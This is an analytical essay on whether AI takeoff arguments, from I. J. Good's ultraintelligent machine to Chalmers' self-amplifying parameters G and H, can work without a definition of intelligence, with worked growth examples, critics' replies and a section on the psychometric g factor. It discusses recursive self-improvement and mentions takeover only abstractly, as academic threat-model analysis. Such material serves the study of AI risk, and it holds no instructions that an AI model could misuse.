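# Can AI takeoff arguments do without a definition of intelligence?

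## What does a takeoff argument claim, and what work does "intelligence" do in it?

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff takes years or less. Most arguments that a takeoff will happen start from the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that did this work better than people do could build a better successor, which could then build a better one still. A takeoff that happens this way is usually called an intelligence explosion.

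Critics of takeoff arguments point out that researchers have no agreed definition of intelligence, that some deny it is a single thing, and that a test that ranks people against one another may not sensibly apply to a computer program. A common reply is that the argument works just as well without the word "intelligence". Whether that is right depends on what the argument claims and where it uses the word.

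### Good's argument

The classic version comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by tying human survival to the early building of an "ultraintelligent machine", and he expected such machines to design all the later ones. The core of his argument takes only a few sentences, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from them. Step by step, it runs like this:

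1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make.

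Good's definition gives no number, scale or unit. It requires the machine to surpass everyone at every activity in a set that includes machine design, so step 3 follows more or less from the definition alone. This requirement is very strict. A machine that beat every engineer at designing machines but was worse than a ten-year-old at following a story would not qualify, though it might be enough for the feedback. The definition also covers only the first machine, and Good doesn't say in what respect the later machines are "better". Presumably they must be better at design, or the chain stops. For the explosion to leave humans behind in more than engineering, they must also be better at the other activities.

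The argument also needs a small step from "designs better machines than people do" to "designs machines better than itself". Chalmers supplies it. A machine that is better than people at design can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design. People designed this machine, so it can design something more intelligent than itself.

Three years earlier the same author had published a looser version that puts the explosion somewhere else. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further percentage of the cost, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. What Good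 expected to explode at that stage was science. He even explained the word in a note: by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had ever developed before. That is a claim about the pace of discovery, which historians could at least try to check without a theory of intelligence. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

### Chalmers' three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which premise is false. He uses three labels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

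1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+, there will be AI++.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long. Every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades. He therefore formally defends a takeoff, but not necessarily a fast one, though he adds that "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after".

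Premise 1 is only that human-level AI will arrive. Chalmers supports it by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and that engineers may one day emulate a brain. The takeoff comes from the other two premises. For premise 2, he argues that people will probably make AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, whereas machine learning seems to be, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

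Premise 3 restates Good's argument as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ system is AI₁, its maker is AI₀, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Each system in the series then creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and after enough steps the series reaches AI++. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

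Chalmers thinks this is the best point for an opponent to attack. Suppose that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, which yields 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Each machine still builds a better one, forever, but the compounded gains never raise intelligence more than about 21% above its starting point. The premise that machines design better machines is therefore too weak to establish an explosion, and the argument also needs a claim about how much better they are. Several commentators on Chalmers' article attacked this point or a similar one. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), an overview of a journal symposium on the article, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander expected diminishing returns in design capacity as intelligence rises.

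Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between systems. Without both assumptions, he says, the notions of AI+ and AI++ do not make sense. To simplify, he also assumes that some measure assigns an intelligence value to every system, but he drops that assumption later in the article.

He also treats intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, as a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. Objecting that machines can't be conscious, or can't really understand anything, therefore doesn't refute the argument, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. The difficulty of defining intelligence remains, because even if everybody agreed to look only at behaviour, they would still have to say which behaviour counts and how to add it up.

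### Speed is a separate matter

Chalmers distinguishes Good's argument from a second one that often accompanies it. In a speed explosion, the machines get faster but need not get any cleverer. Chalmers traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who set it out in 1985, and takes a short version from a 1996 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are themselves human-level programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months and three months. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … approaches four years, and within that time speed would pass every finite limit. As Chalmers says, infinite speed is physically impossible, but the process might still run a long way before it reached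 physical limits.

A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. Speed could increase enormously while the quality of the machines' thinking stayed at the human level, and intelligence could keep rising through slow generations of machines. The two explosions could also happen together. If each new machine were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both grow without limit within the same four years. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence.

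The speed argument depends much less on the contested word "intelligence". It starts from a machine that can do a chip designer's work and then measures only speed, in operations per second, where nobody disputes what "twice as much" means. This may be part of why it appealed to the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Awret reports that Hutter argued for a speed explosion but held that talk of an intelligence explosion first needs a better definition of intelligence. But the speed argument's conclusion is also weaker, because running human-level designers a thousand times faster won't produce an idea they would never find however long they worked.

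### Three uses of one word

In Good's argument and in Chalmers' premises, "intelligence" has three uses, and it is easy to slide between them.

Takeoff arguments use the word "intelligence" for three purposes. The first is to mark a level. "Human-level" and "superhuman" describe where a system stands in relation to people, as do the labels AI, AI+ and AI++. The second is to name what feeds back. The loop runs on skill at designing machines, and calling that skill "intelligence" allows one generation's gain to count as the cause of the next one's. The third is to explain why a takeoff matters. An explosion in the ability to lay out circuits would mainly interest engineers, but people worry or hope about a takeoff because they expect the resulting systems to be able to do science, to persuade, or to fight.

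A definition can suit one of these uses and be useless for another. If intelligence just means one's score on a standard written intelligence test, the definition works quite well as a marker of level, because a program that outscores everyone who has ever taken the test is unambiguously superhuman. But it identifies no feedback, because a high score gives no reason to think that the program can design anything. If intelligence instead means skill at writing AI software, the definition does identify a feedback, since programs with this skill can produce programs that have more of it. But it gives no reason to care about the result, because it doesn't imply that the program could run a laboratory or win an election.

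Good's definition suits all three uses because it includes every intellectual activity. Anyone who prefers a narrower definition that is easier to measure has to show separately that a machine that meets it would also excel at the remaining activities.

### Definitions by measurement, and what the numbers mean

Both definitions in that example are operational, or nearly so. An operational definition gives a term its meaning by specifying how to measure it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that he met the problem in his laboratory, where he reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, and he had to work out what "pressure" could mean at those levels. His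 main example was length. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the Moon by timing a beam of light, and on Bridgman's strict view these are two concepts. Physicists may use one name for both only because the two procedures give the same figures wherever both are possible. He also warned that expressing a quantity as a number can create false confidence, because the number line goes on for ever and people easily assume that the quantity does too.

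Philosophers and psychologists now mostly regard this as an extreme theory of meaning. But one can define a term by a test for a limited purpose without believing that the test captures everything the term means, and psychologists did so early. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring proposed that "intelligence is what the tests test". He admitted that this definition was narrow and offered it as a starting point. He also saw that it doesn't automatically apply to other species. He wrote that an animal's performance in a maze is not a test of intelligence in this sense unless somebody first establishes a correlation between the two. The same is true of a computer program's performance, so such a definition doesn't by itself provide the comparison between systems that Chalmers' second assumption requires. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann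 had similarly complained that people took the US Army's tests of its recruits for something like a foot rule because the results were numbers, although people know how to isolate length in soldiers, bricks or molecules and don't know how to isolate intelligence in the same way.

Even where a test does apply, its numbers may carry less information than they seem to. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by what one can legitimately do with their numbers. A foot race illustrates the three types that matter here. The placings (first, second, third) form an ordinal scale, which only ranks. Second place isn't twice first place, and the placings are the same whether the winner was ahead by a step or by a lap. The clock times at which the runners finish form an interval scale, which also measures differences. Ten past three and twenty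 past three are ten minutes apart, but neither is a multiple of the other. The running times form a ratio scale, on which multiples are meaningful too, so twenty minutes is twice ten.

Chalmers' terms draw on all three. Calling a system AI+ only requires ranking it above the most intelligent human, so an ordinal scale is enough. AI++ requires an interval scale, because it compares the gap between machine and human with the gap between human and mouse. The proportionality thesis is stated in percentages and proportionate increases, which seem to require a ratio scale, since "10% more intelligent" has no fixed meaning without a zero. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales, though he remarked that they are meant to approximate interval scales, and he thought psychologists did not need to say what zero intelligence would be.

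### Four ways to respond

Some critics want a definition first. Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument and wrote about it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, called it a grave sin in a philosophy talk to leave AI, AI+ and AI++ undefined. The published article does define them, but by comparison with human intelligence, so the same complaint applies to "intelligence". Stronger sceptics say that the argument fails because there is no single thing to measure. Others would measure something else. Good used the pace of science, and the economist Robin Hanson, on Awret's account, proposed collective cognitive feats instead of the powers of individual systems. Chalmers himself replaces intelligence with a parameter G, which can be any capacity that feeds back on itself, provided that some capacity H that people care about rises with it.

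## Can the argument be restated without intelligence?

Chalmers introduces G and H in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a section of his 2010 paper. The section is for readers who doubt that any single property deserves the name "intelligence", that a notion that fits people also fits machines, or that abilities that go together in people would go together in a machine. Chalmers sets these doubts aside and asks whether the premises can rely only on "cognitive capacities", meaning specific capacities that can be compared between systems.

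David Chalmers thinks the argument can be restated without judging whether any system is intelligent. His version uses two capacities: G, which helps build systems with more G, and H, which people care about and which rises with G. In the original argument, intelligence filled both roles. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular reasoning ability. People write a program that programs better than they do, that program writes a still better one, and reasoning ability improves along the way.

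Whether this works depends on how strongly G has to feed back on itself and how closely H has to follow G. In a passage he tells readers uninterested in formal details to skip, Chalmers answers both questions with about a page of definitions.

### The definitions

A *parameter* is a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter G measures a capacity if G(a) is greater than G(b) exactly when system a has more of the capacity than system b. Chalmers adds that one might also want the size of the number to correspond to the degree of the capacity, but he doesn't require it.

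One parameter can track another strictly or loosely. G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, whenever G(a) > G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So if one program's programming score is 20% above another's, its reasoning score must be at least 20% higher too. G *loosely tracks* H if, for any level of H, however high, there is some level of G above which every system in the class exceeds it. Suppose H goes up by one point every time G grows tenfold. G then tracks H loosely but not strictly. If H levels off at 50 however large G becomes, G doesn't track H even loosely, because no value of G gets a system past 50. (A percentage score on a fixed test therefore can't serve as H, since nothing scores more than 100%.)

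Chalmers then defines G′(x) as the highest value of G that x can give to a system it creates. If a programmer has a G of 100 and the highest G they can give a program is 110, the programmer's G′ is 110.

Finally, G is *self-amplifying relative to x* if x can create something with more G than itself, so that G′(x) > G(x), and if G strictly tracks G′ in every system downstream from x. A system is downstream from x if a chain of creations leads from x to it and G rises at every link. Strict tracking is the proportionality thesis with G in place of intelligence. If one system has 10% more G than another, the best successor it can build must have at least 10% more G than the best the other can build.

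The restated argument has two premises:

- *Self-amplification:* G is self-amplifying relative to us.
- *Tracking:* G loosely tracks H downstream from us.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be systems whose G and H both far exceed human levels.

Only the words "relative to us" in these definitions refer to the human level. Chalmers notes in his discussion of the original argument that the loop could in principle start from a system that is well below people overall but can still improve itself or design something better. He gives the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines" as a theoretical example, adding that nobody had yet built one and that there were large practical obstacles to doing so. He thinks human beings are the clearest real case of something that can start such a loop.

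### From the premises to an explosion

Suppose people have a G of 100 and the best system they can build, AI₁, has a G of 110. Chalmers calls the ratio between these δ, which here is 1.1. (In the original argument, δ was a difference.) Since AI₁ has 1.1 times the G of people, strict tracking implies that the best system it can build, AI₂, has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system people can build, or 1.1 × 110 = 121. AI₂ can then build a system with a G of at least 133.1. By the same reasoning, the nth system has a G of at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. G therefore passes every finite level, and so does H, because G loosely tracks H.

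At 10% growth per generation, a 100-fold rise takes 49 generations. The table compares this line of successors with two others that also start at 100.

| Line of successors | G after 1 generation | After 3 | After 10 | After 49 | Does G strictly track G′? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gains 10% | 110 | 133 | 259 | 10,672 | Yes |
| Each gains 10 points | 110 | 130 | 200 | 590 | No |
| Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on | 110 | 118 | 121 | 121 | No |

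In all three lines, every system builds a better one. The bottom line is the fading series, which stalls near 21%. Under the definitions, it breaks the premise at the first step because strict tracking fails there. AI₁ is 10% better than its makers, but the best system it can build scores 115.5, which is only 5% better than the best its makers could build.

Strict tracking also fails in the middle line, even though G grows forever there. A 100-fold rise in that line takes 990 generations. The self-amplification premise is therefore stronger than unlimited growth requires, and an opponent can reject it while agreeing that machines will keep building better machines forever.

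Chalmers' own example doesn't quite establish the premise either. He suggests that people can build programs that program better than they do, and that these can build better ones again, but this is true of all three lines in the table. To get the top line, he would also have to claim that a program that is 10% better at programming can write programs that are at least 10% better. Writing ordinary software and writing a better programmer may be different skills, and he gives no separate reason to think that the two improve in proportion.

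The restated conclusion also includes no timescale. In the original argument, Chalmers got "soon after" from an extra assumption, that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. Without a similar assumption, 49 generations could take 49 years at one a year, or about four years at one a month, and only the second would be a fast takeoff.

Leaving out time makes it easier for things other than AI to satisfy the argument's conclusion. In the journal symposium on Chalmers's article, Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because other kinds of growth would also lead to it. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture develops too. Chalmers replied in 2012 that Hanson had ignored the dates. The Flynn effect would add about 90 IQ points in 300 years, which might amount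 to AI+ but not to AI++. This is a good defense of the original argument, but Chalmers could use it for the restated one only by putting the dates back in.

The word "explode" can also overstate H's growth. He says that if G explodes, H will explode with it, but loose tracking only guarantees that H keeps passing new levels. Suppose again that H gains one point for every tenfold rise in G. If G grows 10% a generation, a tenfold rise takes about 24 generations, so H gains one point every 24 generations, for ever. That meets the definition, but if H is the ability to do science and each generation takes a year, people would probably call this slow progress.

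### Asking for less

Few people would believe that anything grows in proportion forever and in every possible kind of system. Chalmers lists several ways to weaken the assumptions so that his argument doesn't require this.

The growth only has to last until AI is far beyond human level. If that means a 100-fold rise in G, it takes log_δ 100 generations, which is the 49 in the example. If it means a 100-fold rise in H, and that requires a 1,000-fold rise in G, it takes log_δ 1000 generations, or 73 at 10%. The fact that the laws of physics must stop the process somewhere therefore doesn't refute the argument. An opponent has to give a reason why it would stop before AI reaches that level.

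The tracking only has to hold within some type of system, such as a family of architectures, as long as systems of this type can build others of the same type. This partly answers the worry that abilities that go together in people may not go together in arbitrary minds, because the argument no longer concerns arbitrary minds. But anyone making the argument has to specify the type. If they define it only as "systems in which the tracking holds", the premise becomes true by definition, and the open question becomes whether anyone can build such systems.

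A third way to weaken the premises concerns H. Most of the capacities people care about don't feed back on themselves. Chalmers' list includes doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. These capacities will explode only if they increase along with one that does feed back, which is hard to believe of happiness. So he lets G track H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. A brilliant designer of machines may well be miserable, but it's a bit more plausible that such a designer could build happy machines. The argument then also requires that designers who could build happy systems choose to do so, whereas under the original premise H would increase whether or not anybody wanted it to.

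Chalmers also allows G and H to amplify each other, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of both. This may well be the most realistic version. A system that designs its successor probably needs to be good at both programming and working out which experiments are worth running, and neither skill alone would keep the loop going. But the more abilities the loop needs, the more the list of them looks like what people ordinarily call intelligence, the notion that the restatement was supposed to avoid.

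### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers sums up the analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity". ("Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion.) Each of the three conditions can fail, so he sorts the obstacles into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. He says he has no knockdown argument against any of them.

*Structural obstacles* are ways self-amplification could fail. G might have an upper limit not far above the human level. People might be unable to build anything better than themselves, so that G′(us) is no greater than G(us) and the loop never starts. Or the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers thinks an upper limit close to us is unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Machines might also get stuck at a local peak, where every small change makes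 them worse. Chalmers responds that there are very many directions in which to improve a mind, and that designers can see a promising kind of design some way off and jump to it without going through small steps.

Chalmers takes shrinking gains more seriously. His main reply is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He suggests that Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average human being, but Turing designed the computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. The example gives this reply little support. Calling the difference between Turing and other people small requires a scale of design ability, and saying that their designs differed by a larger proportion requires a scale for designs. Chalmers offers neither. The example also compares two people in one generation, whereas the proportionality thesis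 is about what happens over many.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of the series, in which each system is better than its maker by at least δ. Chalmers is right about the definition, but it doesn't guarantee that a system that much better will exist at each step. He accepts that one can question whether it will. He says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it.

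The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support and that Chalmers' defence of it does not overcome the case for scepticism. Replacing intelligence with G does not answer this objection, because it changes what is supposed to grow without giving any new reason to expect proportionate growth.

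*Correlation obstacles* are reasons H might not rise with G. For example, programming ability might increase greatly without any gain in the ability to solve scientific problems, wage war or make peace. Chalmers calls the extent of the correlation a substantive open question. He expects enough capacities to rise with G, or at least with the ability to create systems that have them, for the explosion to be interesting. He more or less says that this is a guess, and most of the evidence on which abilities rise together has come later.

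*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters of the original argument, and Chalmers also counts a shortage of energy or other resources among them. He thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of will. A believer in the explosion might answer that a single machine that valued making better machines would be enough to overcome this lack. Chalmers agrees only if that machine comes first, since otherwise other machines might keep it in check. None of this depends on what intelligence is, so the restatement doesn't change it.

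### What are G and H?

Massimo Pigliucci raised the problem of measuring intelligence in the question period and reported the answer on his blog, Rationally Speaking. Chalmers said that the argument depended only on a quantity G, not on intelligence. By Pigliucci's account, G, the cognitive capacities that went with it and the mathematical function connecting them were all unspecified. Chalmers conceded that specifying them would take more work, and Pigliucci agreed sarcastically in his post.

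The published paper does some of this, since its definitions of strict and loose tracking specify what the connection must be like. Chalmers' argument is not defective because it uses letters in place of particular capacities. Its form shows clearly what anyone would have to establish about programming, chip design or any other candidate, but it can't show that anything will explode. Pigliucci is right that showing that requires naming a G and giving evidence that it amplifies itself, then naming an H and giving evidence that it follows. Chalmers' remarks about programming ability suggest where to look, and he claims only that they are "not unreasonable".

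The restatement sidesteps Marcus Hutter's demand for a better definition of intelligence. A proof about G won't explain what it would mean for *intelligence* to explode, though that may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether machines will soon outdo people at science and war.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in the symposium that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something humans care about, so if the argument is sound, its conclusion will still be enormously significant. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise, and that Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

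The first answer is a good one for H, which only has to be something that people care about. It is weaker for G, because more G has to enable a system to build better systems, whether or not people value it. A test that human programmers find hard may be a good measure of their ability to design software but a poor measure of a machine's, if the machine passes using methods that don't help it design anything. If the measure of G is distorted in this way, scores could double every year without any improvement in the ability to build successors.

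Chalmers also uses substitution against critics who think that AI researchers leave something out of intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield held that intelligence involves understanding, not just information processing. He replies that, even if we equate intelligence with understanding, we can build machines with human-level understanding and then go beyond it. Systems with greater understanding, he argues, will be able to create others with greater understanding still. This shows that the argument's form is flexible, but also that one can easily substitute a new capacity without adding evidence, because the last step is again just an assertion that the capacity feeds back on itself.

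Chalmers doesn't accept every substitution, though. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation, which sorts systems into classes by what they can compute at all. He said that ordinary computers can never create a system of a higher class, so a series that starts from ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, ordinary people and Einstein might all belong to the same class, so a measure based only on class is too far from the ordinary notion of intelligence to bear on the argument. That seems right, but it means Chalmers relies on the ordinary notion to judge whether a measure is relevant. In the G and H version, relevance depends on the choice of H, which people have to recognise as something they had reason to care about.

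### Better teachers and better everything

At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that the argument about designing machines may also apply to teaching people. Chalmers calls this one of the most interesting responses he has come across. He describes a "superteacher" as someone we teach to be a better teacher than any who now exists. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers. This would lead to a "teaching explosion" that would far surpass current education.

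Almost nobody expects an explosion in teaching ability, though the reasoning for one is nearly word for word the same as Good's. It also fits the G version if G is teaching ability and G′(x) is the ability of the best teacher whom x can train. Chalmers sees two weak points. First, we may well be unable to train a superteacher, because no simple extension of ordinary teacher training seems likely to produce one. Second, a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers. He suspects that gains fail to carry over in this way even in ordinary cases, and that in extraordinary ones the limits of the pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns.

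A defender of the intelligence explosion can say that machine design differs from teaching, and Chalmers doesn't take the matter further. Most obviously, teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have, whereas a designer can change the machine. Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued over this. One wrote that software doesn't have the constraints of living brain tissue, so one could add some neurons, see whether the system runs mazes better, and keep whatever works, even without a general theory of intelligence. Another asked why the brain's fixed hardware should count as a limit when the computer's does not, since computers also have hard limits on speed and memory. Both have a point. Being able to change more parts of a system makes it more likely that some improvement is available at each step, but it doesn't show that the improvements will stay as large as the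 earlier ones, which they fail to do in the teaching explosion.

Hanson's June 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion" prompted their exchange. It compares the hope for a theory of intelligence with the hope for a general theory of "betterness". Hanson says that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that "theories of betterness can exist, but are unlikely to add great power". If "more intelligent" just means "better at mental tasks", then a machine that raises its own intelligence has found a way to get better at everything, and experience gives little reason to expect a single trick for that.

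The commenter thought the comparison ridiculous. Better tea, better cars and better planets have no mechanism in common, he said, so no single change would improve them all. But he found it perfectly reasonable to suppose that some mechanisms support every kind of intelligent behaviour, and that improving them would improve all of it. Scott Alexander makes a comparison with physical strength that supports this view in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. Strength isn't one thing either, since arms and legs have different muscles. But testosterone makes all the muscles grow, and people who train one part of the body tend to train the others. So "stronger" is a useful word, and we can explain why the different kinds of strength are correlated.

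The commenter and Alexander show that intelligence *could* be more like strength than like betterness. Whether a machine's abilities share common causes in this way is a question of fact. Chalmers' restatement avoids the full force of Hanson's objection because G can be one narrow skill and H another, so the argument doesn't need a theory of getting better at everything. But then each capacity that people hope for or fear needs its own evidence that it increases with G. Anyone who claims that "everything else" will increase with programming ability makes H as broad as betterness again.

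In the scenario as Hanson describes it in *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, a "smarter" AI is one that can do a wide range of mental tasks better "given fixed resources". Adding that qualification would improve the definition of G, since Chalmers doesn't mention resources in his definitions. If a system's programming score depends on how many computers it can use, its owner can raise its G by buying more of them, without improving the system. A rise in G at a fixed cost would be much better evidence that the system itself had improved.

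Hanson's joke about betterness rests on an argument about growth rates, which he explained in 2023 to the podcast host Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Any ordinary corporation, he said, is a sort of superintelligence. It is far more capable than any one person, and it improves itself, but not very fast. People already use code to improve code where they can, as well as to improve warehouses. Investors put their money wherever improvement is cheapest, so the growth we see already reflects everyone's best efforts. On this view, feedback loops are everywhere, and someone who predicts an explosion has to explain why one of them would suddenly run so much faster than the rest.

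Hanania countered that people improve their societies much faster than chimpanzees do, so something much smarter than people might improve itself faster still. Hanson answered that some firms and industries already employ smarter people than others, and that a fund that picked companies by how smart they were would not beat other funds. This reply is weak because a company's share price already reflects what investors expect of it, so the fund could fail to beat the market even if the smart companies were growing much faster than the rest. Hanson's example of the corporation is harder to dismiss. Companies can build better versions of themselves, but their gains generally have not compounded in strict proportion, so something like the middle or bottom line of the table evidently happens in real life.

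### Labels that always double

The self-amplification premise has another weakness, which follows from Chalmers' definitions but which the critics discussed so far don't mention. In any endless line of systems where each builds the next and can build nothing better, the systems can be labelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the nth successor of the first system gets the label 2ⁿ. If G is this label, the nth successor's G′ is 2ⁿ⁺¹, because the best system it can build is the next in line. Every system's G′ is therefore twice its G, so a system with eight times another's G also has eight times the other's G′. This means that G strictly tracks G′ and is self-amplifying relative to the first system.

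The argument used only the fact that each machine can build the next one and nothing better. In the bottom line of the table, real ability never gets more than about 21% above its starting point, but with these labels the tenth successor has a G of 1,024 and the hundredth has a G of more than 10^30. G has exploded, although nobody comparing the hundredth machine with the tenth would notice any difference. The labels even satisfy Chalmers' condition for measuring a capacity, at least within this line, because each machine is slightly better than the one before and the labels put them in the right order.

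Chalmers could rule them out by requiring the size of the number to correspond to the degree of the capacity, but he puts this requirement in brackets and leaves it optional. He says that if the original argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, so he restricts that argument to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive ones. There may be no such intuitions about an arbitrary G, since the point of introducing G was to stop relying on intuitions about intelligence.

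The labels don't make the whole argument trivial, because it still needs the premise that G loosely tracks H. If H is the ability to do science, and it stalls at 21% above the human level along with everything else, then no value of G will get a system past that point. G doesn't track H even loosely, and the argument fails, as it should. But when G only counts generations, the self-amplification premise is empty, and the tracking premise means that H will pass every level if the line of machines goes on long enough. The tracking premise therefore assumes what the argument was supposed to prove about H.

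So G has to be something that people can measure without first looking at which machine built which. Suppose researchers agree in advance on a budget and a large, open-ended supply of programming jobs, and let G be the number of jobs of a given difficulty that a system completes within the budget. It is an open question whether a program that completes 10% more jobs can also write a successor that completes at least 10% more than the best program its own makers could have written, and the answer may well be no. The self-amplification premise then has empirical content again, and researchers can test it over the first few generations before anyone has to judge whether it holds for the fiftieth.

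## What is the g factor, and does the analogy hold?

For more than a century, psychologists have used g, the general factor they extract from the correlations between people's scores on mental tests, without agreeing on what it measures. Defenders of takeoff arguments often cite g as a precedent. They suggest that if psychologists can measure g and make predictions with it before anyone has settled what intelligence is, perhaps AI researchers can do the same with a number of their own. Chalmers mentions that many researchers accept g just before he introduces his own G, which is a different thing.

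### From test scores to g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman started this line of work in 1904 with schoolchildren's marks. Children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and the correlation between marks in French and English was 0.67. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no such tendency.) Psychologists have since found that nearly every mental test correlates positively with nearly every other, a pattern they call the positive manifold.

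Spearman proposed that every score has a general part, which reflects g, and a part specific to the test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If the specific parts have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so one can work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. Here are some invented correlations for four tests:

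| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Digit memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The square of vocabulary's loading equals its correlation with arithmetic times its correlation with puzzles, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles. This gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing vocabulary's correlations with the other tests by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for digit memory. The two correlations not yet used provide a check. Arithmetic and digit memory should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and digit memory at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and they do.

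Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in people's scores on that test that g accounts for. This share is 81% for vocabulary and 36% for digit memory, and it averages 57.5% over the four tests. In real sets of tests the average is usually lower, often between a third and a half. To estimate a person's g, psychologists add up their test scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings. An IQ score is roughly such a sum, rescaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15.

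Real data don't fully pass this check. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), larger studies found that tests still correlate after the influence of g is removed, which Spearman's theory rules out. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than g alone would explain. Psychologists responded by adding factors for narrower groups of abilities, often with g at the top of a hierarchy. The modern claim, which is weaker than Spearman's, is that one factor accounts for much of the overlap between tests and narrower factors for the rest.

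People with higher intelligence test scores do better on average at school and, to a lesser extent, at work. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and school grades. The standard figure for job performance was long 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the narrow range of people in their samples. Their later analysis of studies from this century gave 0.22. Squaring the correlations shows that test scores account for about 29% of the differences in grades and, on Sackett's two figures, between 5% and 10% of the differences in job performance. That's useful to an employer with a thousand applicants, but it isn't enough to predict well how any one of them will perform.

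### Why do the tests correlate?

Psychologists who agree on these figures can still disagree about what produces them. The simplest explanation is that something affects performance on every test. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post gives more ordinary candidates, including schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead, the insulation of nerve fibres, and brain size, which he says correlates with intelligence at about 0.2.

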